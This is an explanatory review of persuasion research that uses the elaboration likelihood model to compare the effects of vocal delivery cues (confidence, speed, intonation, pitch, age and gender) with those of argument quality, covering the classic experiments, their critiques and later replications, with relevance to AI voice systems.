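# Voice Tone, Age and Gender versus Argument Quality in Measuring AI Persuasion

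## Delivery, argument quality and the elaboration likelihood model

Persuasion happens when a message changes what someone thinks about an issue or a product. Researchers measure this attitude change by comparing people's stated positions with those of a control group or with their own earlier answers. AI systems now persuade both in writing and aloud. Chatbots argue about politics, voice assistants recommend products, and automated callers canvass for votes. A spoken message conveys reasons through a voice with a certain tone, speed, apparent age and gender. To work out when the reasons change minds and when the voice does, researchers often start with the elaboration likelihood model (ELM), a theory that the social psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the early 1980s.

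Suppose a speech synthesiser reads a two-minute argument for raising the retirement age in either a flat, hesitant voice or a firm one, and listeners are randomly assigned to one version. Afterwards, those who heard the firm voice agree more with the argument, by six points on a scale from 0 to 100. The words were the same, so the voice made the difference, but it could have done so in at least three ways. Listeners may have hardly followed the reasons and sided with a speaker who sounded sure. They may have followed every step, with the firm voice making each one seem a little better than it was. Or the firm voice may have made them pay attention to good reasons, which then persuaded them, in which case the same voice would have made a bad argument less persuasive. Distinguishing these explanations requires testing the voices with a worse argument, or with listeners who have more or less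 reason to think about it.

A delivery cue is a feature of how a message is presented, such as tone, speed, or the apparent age or gender of the voice, that can change while the words stay the same. Argument quality is how convincing a message's reasons are to people who think about them. Researchers usually set it by pretesting. They collect many arguments, ask a separate group for its thoughts about each, and build a strong message from the arguments that drew favourable thoughts and a weak one from those that drew rebuttals. Elaboration is how much a person thinks about the reasons in a message.

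In *Paralinguistic Features Communicated through Voice can Affect Appraisals of Confidence*, a review of research on confident-sounding voices, Guyer, Briñol and colleagues (2021) place listeners on a continuum of elaboration according to their motivation and ability to think about what they hear. Personal relevance and a sense of responsibility for the judgement raise motivation, as does enjoyment of thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Distraction and time pressure reduce ability. Careful thought needs both motivation and ability, so someone who cares a great deal about pensions but is trying to hold an eight-digit number in mind will not weigh a case for pension reform very well.

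Petty and Cacioppo called the two ends of the continuum the central route, where attitudes change because people think about the reasons given, and the peripheral route, where attitudes change because of simple cues, with little thought about the reasons. Much ordinary listening falls somewhere between, where reasons and cues can both count. As elaboration rises, reasons should have more influence and simple cues less. Attitudes that people reach by careful thought also tend to last longer, resist counter-argument better and predict behaviour better. In 2021, Guyer and colleagues knew of no study that had tested this for voices by comparing the strength of the attitudes left by confident and unconfident speakers.

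### The 1981 experiment

The experiment behind much of this is reported in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981). In it, 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri sat in separate cubicles and listened over headphones to a recording that argued for a new graduation requirement, a comprehensive exam in each student's major subject. The students believed that the university's new chancellor had asked for policy proposals and that their task was to rate the recordings for broadcast quality. The experiment had a factorial design, which randomises two or more factors independently so that researchers can estimate their separate and joint effects.

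The experiment varied personal relevance by having half the students read that the chancellor wanted changes for the following year, and half that the changes would come in ten years, long after they had left. It varied the expertise of the source by telling some students that the recording drew on a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, under a Princeton professor, and others that it drew on a report by a class at a local high school. The third factor was argument quality. The strong version offered statistics and other data, for instance that the exams had reversed a decline in achievement scores elsewhere. The weak version relied on opinion and anecdote, such as a friend of the author's who had taken such an exam and now held a prestigious academic post. Both versions were the same length and contained eight arguments, and people in a pretest found them about equally easy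 to follow.

After listening, the students rated the exam on several scales, which Petty and colleagues combined into a standardised attitude score. Higher scores mean more support for the exam. Eighteen students who heard no message averaged −.18.

| When the exam would start | Expert source, strong arguments | Expert source, weak arguments | Non-expert source, strong arguments | Non-expert source, weak arguments |
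|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year (high relevance) | .64 | −.38 | .61 | −.58 |
| In ten years (low relevance) | .40 | .25 | −.12 | −.64 |

On average across these cells, strong arguments beat weak ones by about 1.1 when the exam was a year away, while the expert source beat the high-school class by only about 0.12. When the exam was ten years away, the advantage of strong arguments fell to about 0.34 and that of the expert source rose to about 0.7. Argument quality therefore mattered more to students with something at stake, while the others responded mostly to the source. Memory does not explain this difference. The students recalled somewhat more of the strong arguments than of the weak ones (4.2 against 3.2), but how many they recalled had almost no correlation with how far they agreed.

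The experiment's statistical evidence was weaker than its fame suggests. With about 18 people in each cell, the interaction between relevance and expertise (how much the effect of one depends on the level of the other) only just reached conventional statistical significance. The evidence for an interaction between relevance and argument quality was somewhat stronger.

A more basic limit for the study of voices is that the same man spoke on every tape. The cue was a printed description of where the report came from, so the results apply to tone, age or gender only by analogy. The students also rated how qualified the speaker was, and the arguments moved this rating more (7.6 for strong, 4.9 for weak) than the printed description did (6.8 against 5.7). They rated his voice higher when the exam was ten years off than when it was imminent, although the timing appeared only in the written background.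 These voice ratings had almost no relation to agreement. Voice ratings are therefore a poor substitute for randomising the voice and measuring attitudes, because they can also reflect the content and the situation.

Chaiken (1980) had published a similar pair of experiments the year before. In one, people heard either two or six arguments from a likeable or an unlikeable communicator. Involved participants changed their opinions more after six arguments and did not respond to likeability, while uninvolved participants responded to likeability but not to the number of arguments. In the second experiment, uninvolved people changed their opinions more after one argument from a likeable communicator than after five from an unlikeable one, and involved people showed a slight tendency in the opposite direction. Petty and colleagues pointed out that a listener can notice that a message has a lot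 of arguments without thinking about any of them, so the number of arguments may itself be a simple cue. They therefore used eight arguments in both versions of their own message.

Chaiken's work grew into the heuristic-systematic model, the ELM's closest rival. In systematic processing, people scrutinise the content carefully, and in heuristic processing they apply rules of thumb such as "experts can be trusted". People think only until they feel confident enough in their judgement, and both kinds of processing can happen at once, so a listener might weigh the reasons and still give the speaker some credit for sounding sure. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, a reference article, contrasts this with the trade-off in the ELM, where cues have less effect as people think more, but adds that the two models are very hard to tell apart in experiments. The models differ even less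 on voices, because the ELM has its own explanation of how a cue can affect people who are thinking hard.

### Five roles for a voice

In 1981, the source's expertise was treated as a simple cue. In the current ELM, any feature of a message or its source can affect attitudes in several ways, depending on how much the listener is thinking. Guyer and colleagues discuss five of these ways for vocal confidence, which is how sure of themselves a speaker sounds, judged from prosody (the pitch, melody, loudness, rhythm and speed of speech).

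When listeners give a speaker's reasons little thought, they can use the voice as a simple cue and conclude that she is probably right because she sounds certain. The quality of her reasons then has little effect on their judgment.

A speaker's voice can influence listeners' conclusions even when they think carefully. This is biased processing, in which a cue pushes careful thought towards favourable or unfavourable conclusions, and it is most likely when the evidence is ambiguous. For example, a survey figure that could be read two ways can seem convincing from a confident speaker and weak from a hesitant one.

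When nothing else has determined how much a listener will think about a message, the speaker's voice can. A confident speaker may seem worth listening to closely, and that attention makes strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so. *Falling vocal intonation signals speaker confidence and conditionally boosts persuasion* (Vaughan-Johnston, 2024) found this effect for sentences that end on a falling pitch. Voice can also reduce scrutiny, because very fast speech is hard to follow and a listener may trust a confident speaker enough to stop checking the arguments. In both cases, weak arguments become more persuasive and strong ones less so.

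A voice can also be an argument when it bears on the merits of the case. If a graduate of a public-speaking course advertises the course, a confident voice is evidence that the course works, but it would not be evidence for a photography course. In an experiment that Guyer and colleagues describe, a confident voice improved attitudes towards a public-speaking course but not towards a photography course.

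Finally, a voice can change how much people trust thoughts they have already had. Someone who has just thought of objections to a proposal may rely on them more after hearing a confident speaker raise the same ones. The effect strengthens whatever thoughts the listener already has, so it can work against a proposal as easily as for it.

The first three roles leave different marks on attitude scores. The numbers below are invented. They give mean agreement from 0 to 100 after strong or weak arguments in a plain or a confident voice. *V* is the average effect of the confident voice, and *I* is the interaction between voice and argument quality:

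*V* = ½[(strong confident − strong plain) + (weak confident − weak plain)]

*I* = (strong confident − strong plain) − (weak confident − weak plain)

| Role of the voice | Elaboration | Strong, plain | Strong, confident | Weak, plain | Weak, confident | *V* | *I* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cue | Low | 52 | 62 | 48 | 58 | +10 | 0 |
| Simple cue | High | 70 | 70 | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
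| Bias on thoughts | Low | 52 | 52 | 48 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Bias on thoughts | High | 70 | 78 | 35 | 43 | +8 | 0 |
| Amount of thought | Low | 52 | 52 | 48 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Amount of thought | Middling | 60 | 66 | 43 | 37 | 0 | +12 |
| Amount of thought | High | 70 | 70 | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |

To test whether a voice changes how much people think about a message, a study needs a condition in which they would otherwise think a moderate amount. A voice cannot change the amount of thought when distraction already keeps it low or high stakes already keep it high.

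An experimenter who tests only a strong message would see a gain of 10, 8 or 6 points, and could report any of these as "a confident voice persuades". Adding a weak message shows whether the voice changes the amount of thought, since in that case the confident voice hurts the weak message as much as it helps the strong one, and the average effect is zero. It does not separate a simple cue from a bias, because both make strong and weak messages more persuasive. To separate those, the experimenter has to vary elaboration, for instance by distracting some listeners and giving others a quiet room and a reason to care. Recording listeners' thoughts also helps. If the voice biases thinking, listeners who heard the confident version should list more favourable thoughts about the proposal, whereas if it is a simple cue, their attitudes should change but their thoughts should not.

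A voice that serves as an argument would produce the same numbers as the bias row, so researchers would need to switch to a topic where the voice is irrelevant to tell the two apart. A voice that affects people's trust in their own thoughts would widen the gap between strong and weak messages, much as extra thought does, but among people who are already thinking hard. Detecting this effect requires asking listeners how confident they are in their thoughts. Real voices may well do several of these things at once, and real data will be less tidy than these patterns.

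Because a variable can play so many roles, a researcher can explain almost any result afterwards by naming whichever role fits, as Simply Psychology points out. This criticism is fair when a study infers the role from attitude scores alone, but it is much weaker when the experimenter sets the level of elaboration in advance and predicts which row of the table the results will match.

### Predictions for tone, age and gender

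The ELM is easier to apply to tone than to age or gender, because listeners largely agree on what tone signals. From studies of both speakers and listeners, Guyer and colleagues conclude that louder, faster speech with a lower pitch and falling sentence endings sounds more confident. The ELM then makes fairly definite predictions. A confident tone should increase agreement among distracted or indifferent listeners regardless of argument quality. Among attentive listeners, it should do so mainly by biasing how they interpret ambiguous evidence. Among listeners in between, it may increase or decrease how closely they scrutinize the arguments. These effects depend on what listeners take the sound to mean, so a low voice caused by a cold does not sound confident, nor does a high voice caused by helium sound unsure.

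The meaning of age and gender cues varies far more. The ELM predicts when and how such a cue should act, but not whether older voices persuade more than younger ones, or women's more than men's. That depends on listeners' stereotypes, which change with the subject and the audience. An older voice might suggest experience in an advertisement for pensions and ignorance in one for a video game. Role congruity theory, which concerns how people judge women and men against the roles they expect of them, is one attempt to predict the effect of gender. According to the ELM, a stereotype should work most directly on people who are paying little attention. For careful listeners, it should affect how they interpret unclear evidence, and age or gender should serve as an argument only where it bears on the claim, as when a speaker describes her own experience of menopause in recommending a treatment.

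Gender is also hard to isolate because men's voices are lower on average and listeners hear low pitch as confident. Swapping a female voice for a male one therefore usually changes how confident the speaker sounds. Guyer and colleagues report that a low voice gives men an advantage in many settings, whereas it can help women at work but also make them seem masculine or less attractive to listeners. An experiment with one male and one female recording cannot separate the effects of gender and perceived confidence. It would have to match the two voices on how confident they sound, or vary confidence within each gender.

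Under the ELM, voice can influence even careful listeners, so the 1981 result does not prove that they are immune to it. As people think more, voice has less effect as a simple cue, but it can bias their thoughts. In experiments that gave listeners a quiet setting and a sense of responsibility for their answers, low pitch still made their attitudes more favourable by making their thoughts more favourable.

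Listeners who suspect that a voice has swayed them, and do not want it to, may also correct their judgement in the other direction. Sometimes they overcorrect and favour the less confident speaker. They base the correction on their own theory of how the voice affected them, which may be wrong. Someone who knows that a company chose an AI system's age and gender seems to have a good reason to discount both. Whether people do so is an empirical question, since the ELM allows for either result.

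### Two objections

Critics have long complained that argument quality is defined only by its effects. If strong arguments are the ones that drew favourable thoughts in a pretest, then saying that they persuade people who think about them comes close to saying that persuasive arguments persuade. Areni, in *The Effects of Structural and Grammatical Variables on Persuasion*, describes argument quality in this literature as an expedient methodological tool with little conceptual content. An experiment by Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, suggested that the usual contrast between strong and weak arguments also confounds strength, roughly how well an argument supports the consequence it claims, with valence, how much the audience likes that consequence. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* (2020)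 examined the weak arguments in published studies and found that some claimed consequences that were irrelevant to the participants, while others claimed undesirable consequences and were therefore arguments against the proposal.

The best reply to the charge of circularity is that the pretest shows only that people who are asked for their thoughts prefer one set of arguments. The prediction that the gap between the sets will be three times as large for an exam next year as for an exam in ten years could have failed, so it is not circular. Argument quality can therefore still be used to detect thought, but this does not make the ELM a theory of good arguments or help explain why one AI system's case is better than another's. The reply also does not justify using weak messages that are really counterarguments. A listener may need very little thought to notice that a consequence is bad, and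 then a large gap between strong and weak messages no longer shows careful thinking.

In 1999, the psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson rejected the idea of two routes. Their unimodel treats cues and arguments as the same kind of evidence, which people use through the same if-then reasoning. People can infer that the exam is probably sound if an expert supports it or if it raised scores elsewhere. Evidence varies in length, complexity and relevance. In ELM experiments, they argued, the cue was usually short and simple and the arguments long and demanding, so only motivated people used the arguments. According to Simply Psychology, Kruglanski and Thompson held that the pattern reverses when the cue is the difficult part, as when an expert's résumé runs to several pages and sways only those who think hard enough to take it in.

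This criticism applies at least partly to the 1981 experiment. Its source cue was a phrase in the background notes, while its arguments filled a whole recording, so comparing their effects confounds the kind of evidence with the effort needed to use it. The strong and weak messages were matched in length and difficulty, however, so those factors cannot explain why argument quality mattered more to the students who would face the exam.

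Defenders of the ELM reply that the same information can play different roles for different people. A tired patient may take "doctor" as reason enough, while one who faces major surgery examines the doctor's record. They can also fairly say that the ELM is consistent with a long résumé swaying only careful readers, since credentials can serve as arguments under the model. The two sides now disagree less about results than about whether to describe them as one process or several. For spoken messages, the more useful part of the unimodel is its warning about effort. A voice is about the easiest evidence for a listener to take in, because it is present from the first word to the last. If it outweighs the reasons when people are distracted, that may reflect this ease rather than anything special about sound.

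### What replications have found

The ELM's central prediction is that argument quality matters more when people think more. According to Simply Psychology, a 2015 meta-analysis by Christopher Carpenter, covering 134 effects, broadly confirmed this. *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, an earlier meta-analysis by Johnson and Eagly (1989), raised the concern that only researchers with links to Petty and Cacioppo could produce the results that the ELM predicts. Petty and Cacioppo had blamed failed replications on changes that later researchers made to essential parts of the design.

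The most discouraging replication is of *Central and Peripheral Routes*, a 1983 study by Petty, Cacioppo and David Schumann that used advertisements for a disposable razor with strong or weak claims and famous or ordinary endorsers. In 2015, Kerr, Schultz and colleagues repeated it in *Does Traditional Advertising Theory Apply to the Digital World?* with 218 participants in Australia, 315 in the United Kingdom and 140 in the United States, and reproduced 3 of 27 findings. They suggest that consumers in a digital world may process advertising differently.

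Their own checks suggest that the test materials explain much of the failure. In Australia and the United States, participants found the strong claims no more persuasive than the weak ones, and only 36 per cent recognised the endorsers, against 94 per cent in 1983. Without a perceived difference in argument quality, those two samples could not show when quality matters. The British sample was a better test because participants there did rate the strong claims as more persuasive. Those claims significantly improved attitudes only among the less involved participants, the reverse of the prediction, but the difference between the two involvement groups was not itself significant. The British sample therefore counts against the ELM only weakly.

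A well-known claim about confidence has also failed a replication. It held that non-experts persuade better when they sound certain and experts when they sound unsure, because a mismatch between source and manner attracts attention. FORRT's *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About*, an entry in a database of replications, records the 2024 attempt by Løhre and colleagues. Expressing certainty gave experts a small advantage (0.28 of a standard deviation) and non-experts a smaller one that could have been chance (0.10). Confidence seems to help a little, even when the speaker is an expert.

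The most informative replication tested need for cognition, or how much people enjoy thinking. In the classic finding, people who enjoy thinking more respond more to argument quality. Many Labs 3, a large multi-site project, did not find this effect. Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu argued that its procedure was at fault and obtained the effect with a revised one. In *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017) compared the two procedures at nine sites with 1,219 people. The effect appeared under the revised procedure but was much smaller than Luttrell's team had reported, and the data did not show that the revised procedure worked better than the old one.

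The effect size was small by the usual conventions (*f*² = 0.025). A researcher needs roughly 315 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an interaction of that size. With the 145 people in the 1981 experiment, the chance is slightly under one in two. Need for cognition is a personality trait, and directly manipulating relevance or distraction may well have a stronger effect. But distinguishing a simple cue from a bias requires comparing the effect of a voice at different levels of elaboration, and an experiment that plays one message in two voices to a few dozen people per group is very unlikely to succeed at this.

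## Experiments on human voices: confidence, speed and argument strength

*Speech Rate, Intonation, and Pitch* (Guyer, Fabrigar and Vaughan-Johnston, 2019) reports three experiments, each with roughly 400 people, that compared voices at high and low elaboration. These are the closest tests of the ELM's claim that the same voice can persuade attentive and inattentive listeners by different means.

### Confidence at low and high elaboration

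The 394 people in Experiment 1 listened to a recorded passage about the benefits of phosphate-based laundry detergent, a subject few of them were likely to have firm opinions about. The experiment crossed three factors with two levels each, giving eight groups of about 49 people.

Two of the factors changed the voice. Half the listeners heard fast speech and half heard slow speech. Digital editing made the speaker's pitch either fall at the ends of sentences, as in a plain statement, or rise, as it often does in a question. The remaining factor was elaboration. According to Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues (2024), the experimenters raised listeners' motivation and ability to think in one condition and lowered both in the other, for instance by stressing that the message was personally relevant or by distracting people while they listened.

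Fast speech and falling intonation at the ends of sentences each made the speaker seem more confident, and perceived confidence affected attitudes at both levels of elaboration. At high elaboration, it made listeners' thoughts more favourable, which in turn improved their attitudes. At low elaboration, it improved attitudes directly, without making thoughts more favourable. This matches the ELM, which predicts that confidence will bias the thoughts of careful listeners and act as a simple cue for the rest. The high-elaboration result is also direct evidence that a voice can sway people who are listening carefully.

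That conclusion depends on how well the study measured each step between voice and attitude. Guyer and colleagues randomised the voice, but they could only measure how confident the speaker seemed, what listeners thought and their final attitudes. A listener who liked the detergent simply because the speaker sounded confident might then have reported favourable thoughts to match. The results for distracted listeners are some evidence against this, because they should have done the same, yet the confident voice changed their attitudes without changing the thoughts they reported. But distraction probably also leaves people with fewer and vaguer thoughts, and a noisy measure of those thoughts could miss a real link. The experiment also did not vary argument quality, so attitude scores alone cannot confirm that attentive listeners were weighing the reasons.

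Experiments 2 and 3, with 412 and 397 people, raised or lowered the voice's pitch instead of varying speed and intonation, again at high and low elaboration. In their 2021 review, Guyer and colleagues report that the low voice seemed more confident and was more persuasive. The bias effect and the simple-cue effect both appeared again. The researchers also tested explanations other than perceived confidence and found no support for them.

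At a given level of elaboration, each pitch experiment compares two groups of about 100 people. Groups of that size give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, but only about a 30 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2. No group heard the speaker's natural pitch, so lowering the voice may have made it more persuasive, or raising it may have made it less persuasive. This matters for choosing a voice because, if the effect comes from raising the pitch, an ordinary voice may already be about as persuasive as a deep one.

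### Fast speech as a cue and as an obstacle

Research on speed is older and its results are more mixed. Miller and colleagues (1976) had speakers talk fast or slowly, and attributed the advantage of fast speech to credibility, because listeners assumed a quick speaker knew the subject. Apple, Streeter and Krauss (1979) studied how pitch and speed affect what people infer about a speaker, including honesty and anxiety. Such inferences don't show whether listeners changed their attitudes, although researchers often cite this work as evidence that fast talkers persuade better.

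Other researchers found that fast talkers seem condescending or less kind, or that speed doesn't affect persuasion. Guyer, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Vocal Speed and Processing of Persuasive Messages*, attribute some of this disagreement to how the studies were done. Someone who tries to talk faster may also talk louder or at a higher pitch. Studies that used video added a face and gestures, and compressing a recording can make a voice sound unnatural.

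Argument quality accounts for more of the disagreement. Moore and colleagues (1986) compressed recordings and found that fast speech made strong arguments less persuasive and weak arguments more persuasive, which is expected if listeners could not keep up. *Speed of Speech and Persuasion* (Smith and Shaffer, 1995) then tested credibility and comprehension together. Participants heard strong or weak arguments at 180 or 220 words a minute, in a message of moderate or high personal relevance.

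Fast speech made listeners worse at distinguishing strong arguments from weak ones, whether the issue was moderately or highly relevant to them. When it was moderately relevant, fast speech also increased overall agreement because listeners found the speaker more credible. Neither agreement nor credibility increased among listeners for whom the issue was highly relevant.

These two effects can produce contradictory findings. Suppose, hypothetically, that fast speech makes the speaker seem more credible, which adds 6 points of agreement to any message. Suppose it also reduces scrutiny, which takes 5 points from a strong message and adds 5 to a weak one. The strong message then gains 1 point and the weak one gains 11. A researcher who tests only strong arguments will report that speed hardly matters, while one who tests only weak arguments will report that fast speech is very persuasive. In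 the notation of the previous section, *V* is +6 and *I* is −10. For highly involved listeners, who ignore the credibility cue, *V* would be 0 and *I* would still be −10.

Comparing two speeds also cannot show whether the effect of speed is curved. Guyer and colleagues used seven speeds across six experiments with 3,958 people. In the first, 332 Canadian undergraduates heard a woman argue for a plan to reduce tuition fees for students who work part-time for their university. In the strong version, the plan promised smaller classes and had the backing of student groups. In the weak version, it offered cosmetic campus improvements and had only the administration's support. To keep elaboration moderate, the recording left unclear whether the students' own university was considering the plan.

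| Words per minute | Rated confidence (1 to 7) | Share of thoughts relevant to the message | Effect of argument quality on attitudes (partial *η*²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 2.95 | 56.4% | .03 |
| 148 | 4.70 | 76.4% | .15 |
| 192 | 5.89 | 81.4% | .10 |
| 197 | 5.39 | 75.0% | .06 |

Partial *η*² is the share of the variation in attitudes that argument quality accounts for, after excluding the variation due to other factors. It was smallest at the slowest speed, largest at 148 words a minute and smaller again above that. Very slow speech may bore or tire people, and they can't keep up with very fast speech. If the peak is around 150 words a minute, Smith and Shaffer, whose slower speed was 180, would have seen only the decline. Attitudes were also, on average, roughly one point higher on the seven-point scale for the fastest recording than for the slowest, so speed seems to have made the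 speaker more persuasive in general.

Two details make this experiment less convincing. The two fastest recordings differed by only 5 words a minute, yet rated confidence fell by half a point between them and the effect of argument quality shrank. A speed difference of under 3 per cent seems unlikely to cause both changes, so chance or a flaw in the editing may have affected the results at the fastest speeds. The weak message also mentioned a "substantial reduction in leisure time", which a student can dislike without much thought, so the gap between the two messages does not measure scrutiny alone.

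The researchers publicly preregistered the design and analyses of Experiment 2. They played the same woman's recording at 113, 174 and 202 words a minute to students at a Spanish university and analysed data from 307 of them. The gap between strong and weak arguments was about the same at 113 and 174 words a minute and narrower at 202. This supports the decline at high speed but not the improvement from slow to normal speech. The researchers had originally predicted a straight line and turned to a curve only after looking at all their data together. Many of these students were probably listening in a second language, which would make fast speech harder to follow.

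When Guyer and colleagues pooled all six experiments, the curve was statistically significant (*p* = .031) but much shallower. The coefficient for curvature was −17.4 in Experiment 1, −14.0 in Experiment 2 and −2.6 in the pooled data, so the four supplementary experiments presumably showed little curvature on their own. Taken at face value, the pooled coefficient implies that speaking 30 percentage points faster or slower than the middle of the range narrows the gap between strong and weak arguments by about 0.2 of a point. The gap averages about one point, so this is a modest effect over a wider range of speeds than most speakers use.

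The pooled data are more informative about why speed affects scrutiny. Listeners rated how well they could follow the speaker, how motivated they felt to listen and how confident the speaker seemed. Controlling for their ability to follow reduced the curvature from −2.56 to −0.65, while controlling for perceived confidence instead left it at −2.39. Because listeners gave these ratings after the message, the ratings do not establish what caused what, but they fit Smith and Shaffer's results. Fast speech persuades partly because it sounds confident or credible, and it separately weakens scrutiny because people lose track of the argument.

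### Falling endings at moderate elaboration

Intonation is a better way than speed to test whether confidence itself affects how much people think, because changing the pitch of a sentence's last word leaves the rest as easy to follow. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues tested this in three experiments at moderate elaboration. They left it unclear whether the proposal would affect the listeners and did not distract them. Listeners found rising and falling voices equally easy to understand in the two experiments that measured this.

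In Experiment 1, students at a Spanish university heard a man argue for a tax on junk food. In the strong version, he cited an Oxford professor and the Spanish Diabetes Association and promised funding for several healthy-living programmes. In the weak version, he relied on sources such as an unnamed college student and promised only partial funding for a few people. The researchers raised or lowered the pitch of the last word by 35 hertz in 12 of the 22 sentences, which altered 4.4 per cent of the words.

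Experiment 2 tested Canadian students, using a woman's voice and the tuition plan. It included larger and smaller changes in pitch, but listeners did not notice the difference. Experiment 3 tested British online workers, again used the man's voice and the junk food tax, and altered either 25 or 75 per cent of the sentences. The table gives the average rating after falling endings minus the average after rising ones, on seven-point scales. *V* and *I* are calculated from the published differences.

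| Experiment | Perceived confidence | Attitude, strong arguments | Attitude, weak arguments | *V* | *I* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (277 people) | +0.73 | +0.38 | −0.24 | +0.07 | +0.62 |
| 2 (321 people) | +0.43 | +0.38 | −0.47 | −0.05 | +0.85 |
| 3, 75% of sentences (228 people) | +1.13 | +0.40 | −0.36 | +0.02 | +0.76 |
| 3, 25% of sentences (219 people) | +0.66 | +0.19 | +0.47 | +0.33 | −0.28 |

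In the first three rows, falling endings made strong arguments more persuasive by about 0.4 of a point, or roughly 0.3 of a standard deviation. They made weak arguments less persuasive by a similar or slightly smaller amount, so the average effect of the voice was close to zero. The ELM predicts this pattern when a voice changes how much listeners think about the arguments. The interaction was significant in all three rows (*p* = .042, .001 and .023), but only Experiment 2 provided enough evidence to confirm the gain for strong arguments and the loss for weak ones separately.

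Experiment 2 also asked people to list their thoughts. After falling endings, 75.8 per cent of these thoughts were relevant to the message, compared with 66.5 per cent after rising endings. Favourable thoughts were also more closely associated with favourable attitudes after falling endings. The share of relevant thoughts is better evidence that people thought more, because the closer association could equally mean that a confident voice made them trust the thoughts they already had.

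The absence of an interaction in the last row of the table, where 25 per cent of sentences had altered endings, is harder to explain. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues suggest that intonation affects scrutiny only once the share of altered endings passes a threshold somewhere between 25 and 50 per cent. But even at 25 per cent, falling endings made the speaker seem more confident by 0.66 of a point, more than in Experiment 2, where the interaction was largest. If perceived confidence makes people listen more closely, a similar difference in confidence should have had a similar effect. Either the absence of an interaction was due to chance, which is quite possible with 219 people, or confidence is not the whole explanation.

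Other evidence for confidence as the mechanism is also mixed. Confidence did not account for the effect in Experiments 1 and 2, but it did in the 75 per cent condition of Experiment 3 and when the researchers combined the experiments' data. No experiment included an unaltered voice, so the effect may have come from rising endings reducing scrutiny rather than falling endings increasing it. Listeners may have found it odd that a man made plain statements about tax policy sound like questions, and given some of their attention to him instead of the argument. That would explain the smaller share of relevant thoughts without any role for confidence.

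Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues did not preregister these experiments, but they disclosed an unpublished one in which the interaction was not significant. When they added it to the others, the overall interaction and the benefit for strong arguments remained, but the harm to weak arguments disappeared. A safer reading is that falling endings make strong arguments more persuasive and have little effect on weak ones. Guyer's 2016 doctoral thesis, *Investigating Multiple Roles of Vocal Confidence in Persuasion*, reported an experiment on intonation at moderate elaboration that found no evidence for the proposed mechanism. That experiment may be one of the datasets already counted here, so it should not count as a further failure.

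Across these results and the detergent experiment, falling intonation appears to play three roles, depending on how carefully people listen. Distracted listeners take it as a reason to agree, careful listeners think more favourably about what they hear, and people in between pay closer attention to the arguments. This evidence comes from separate studies with different topics and audiences. A complete test would compare strong and weak arguments at low, moderate and high elaboration in one design, and none of these studies did so.

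### Speakers who set out to persuade

People trying to persuade someone usually change several features of their voice at once. *How the Voice Persuades* (Van Zant and Berger, 2019) points out that researchers who edit recordings choose "high" and "low" levels of a vocal cue somewhat arbitrarily, and that a real speaker may add other cues that cancel its effect. Van Zant and Berger instead let speakers decide how to use their voices.

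In the first experiment, 24 people read the same product review aloud twice, once normally and once trying to persuade a listener to buy the product. Other participants each heard one recording and rated how likely they would be to buy the product and how satisfied they would be with it. Because each speaker read the same words both times, differences between the versions reflect how speakers used their voices rather than who they were.

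Half the listeners also read that the manufacturer had paid the speaker. Van Zant and Berger used this disclosure to test whether a persuasive voice works only because people fail to notice the attempt to persuade them. If so, the disclosure should weaken the voice's effect, but it should make little difference if the voice works by making the speaker sound confident.

Four experiments supported the second explanation better than the first. The persuasive readings influenced attitudes and, in the last experiment, choices, even when listeners could tell that the speaker was trying to persuade them. Speakers seemed more confident without seeming less sincere, and listeners concluded that the speakers believed more strongly in what they were saying. The ELM allows for people to discount a voice that they suspect has swayed them, but these listeners did not do so just because they knew the speaker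 wanted to sell them something.

These experiments tested detection against confidence, so they do not show whether the confident readings acted as a simple cue or biased people's thoughts about the product.

Van Zant and Berger also analysed which features of the voice had changed, and repeated the analysis with new speakers. When trying to persuade, people spoke louder and varied their volume more, and both changes made them seem more confident and more persuasive. According to passages from the paper quoted by Temple Law School, speakers also raised and varied their pitch and spoke faster, but these changes had no effect on attitudes.

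Earlier evidence about loudness was weaker. Packwood (1974) asked three judges to rate 900 recordings of counsellors, and found that the speakers were louder in the 24 most persuasive recordings than in the 15 least persuasive. This result compares only the extremes of a large collection, and it concerns perceived persuasiveness. Van Zant and Berger measured listeners' attitudes to a product, but they randomised the instruction to persuade rather than loudness. A speaker who raises her voice may also articulate more clearly or sound more enthusiastic. Showing that loudness alone persuades would require changing only the volume of a recording.

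The results for pitch and speed seem to conflict with those from the edited recordings, in which a lower pitch and faster speech made speakers sound more confident and more persuasive. This may be partly because people's pitch tends to rise when they speak louder. The gain from volume and the loss from higher pitch would then occur together in natural speech and be hard to separate in an analysis of a few dozen speakers. Natural changes in speed are also probably smaller than the ones experimenters make. Researchers need both edited recordings, to isolate the effect of one feature, and natural ones, to measure the effect speakers actually achieve.

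Each of these experiments used only one speaker. One man recorded Experiments 1 and 3 on intonation, one woman recorded Experiment 2, and one woman recorded both of the main experiments on speed. Testing hundreds of listeners makes the estimate for one voice more precise, but it doesn't show that another voice would produce the same result. Speakers differ in their natural pitch and pace, and listeners may interpret the same cue differently in a man and a woman. Roche, Asaro and colleagues, in *Gender stereotypes and social perception of vocal confidence*, describe rising intonation as a common sign of low confidence in both sexes, but note that listeners' judgements of vocal emotion sometimes depend on the speaker's gender. Experiment 2 produced the largest interaction of the intonation experiments, but its topic, arguments and audience differed as well as its speaker.

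Most of the messages were also scripted, and listeners could not reply. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues suggest that in a conversation, someone who speaks only in firm declarations may seem uninterested in the other person, while an occasional rising ending may sound open-minded. A confident tone may also lose its effect once the speaker has turned out to be wrong. In Australian English, speakers can use a rising ending to check that the listener has understood, without suggesting doubt. Researchers cannot detect any of these effects by playing a recording of a few minutes to students in Canada or Spain.

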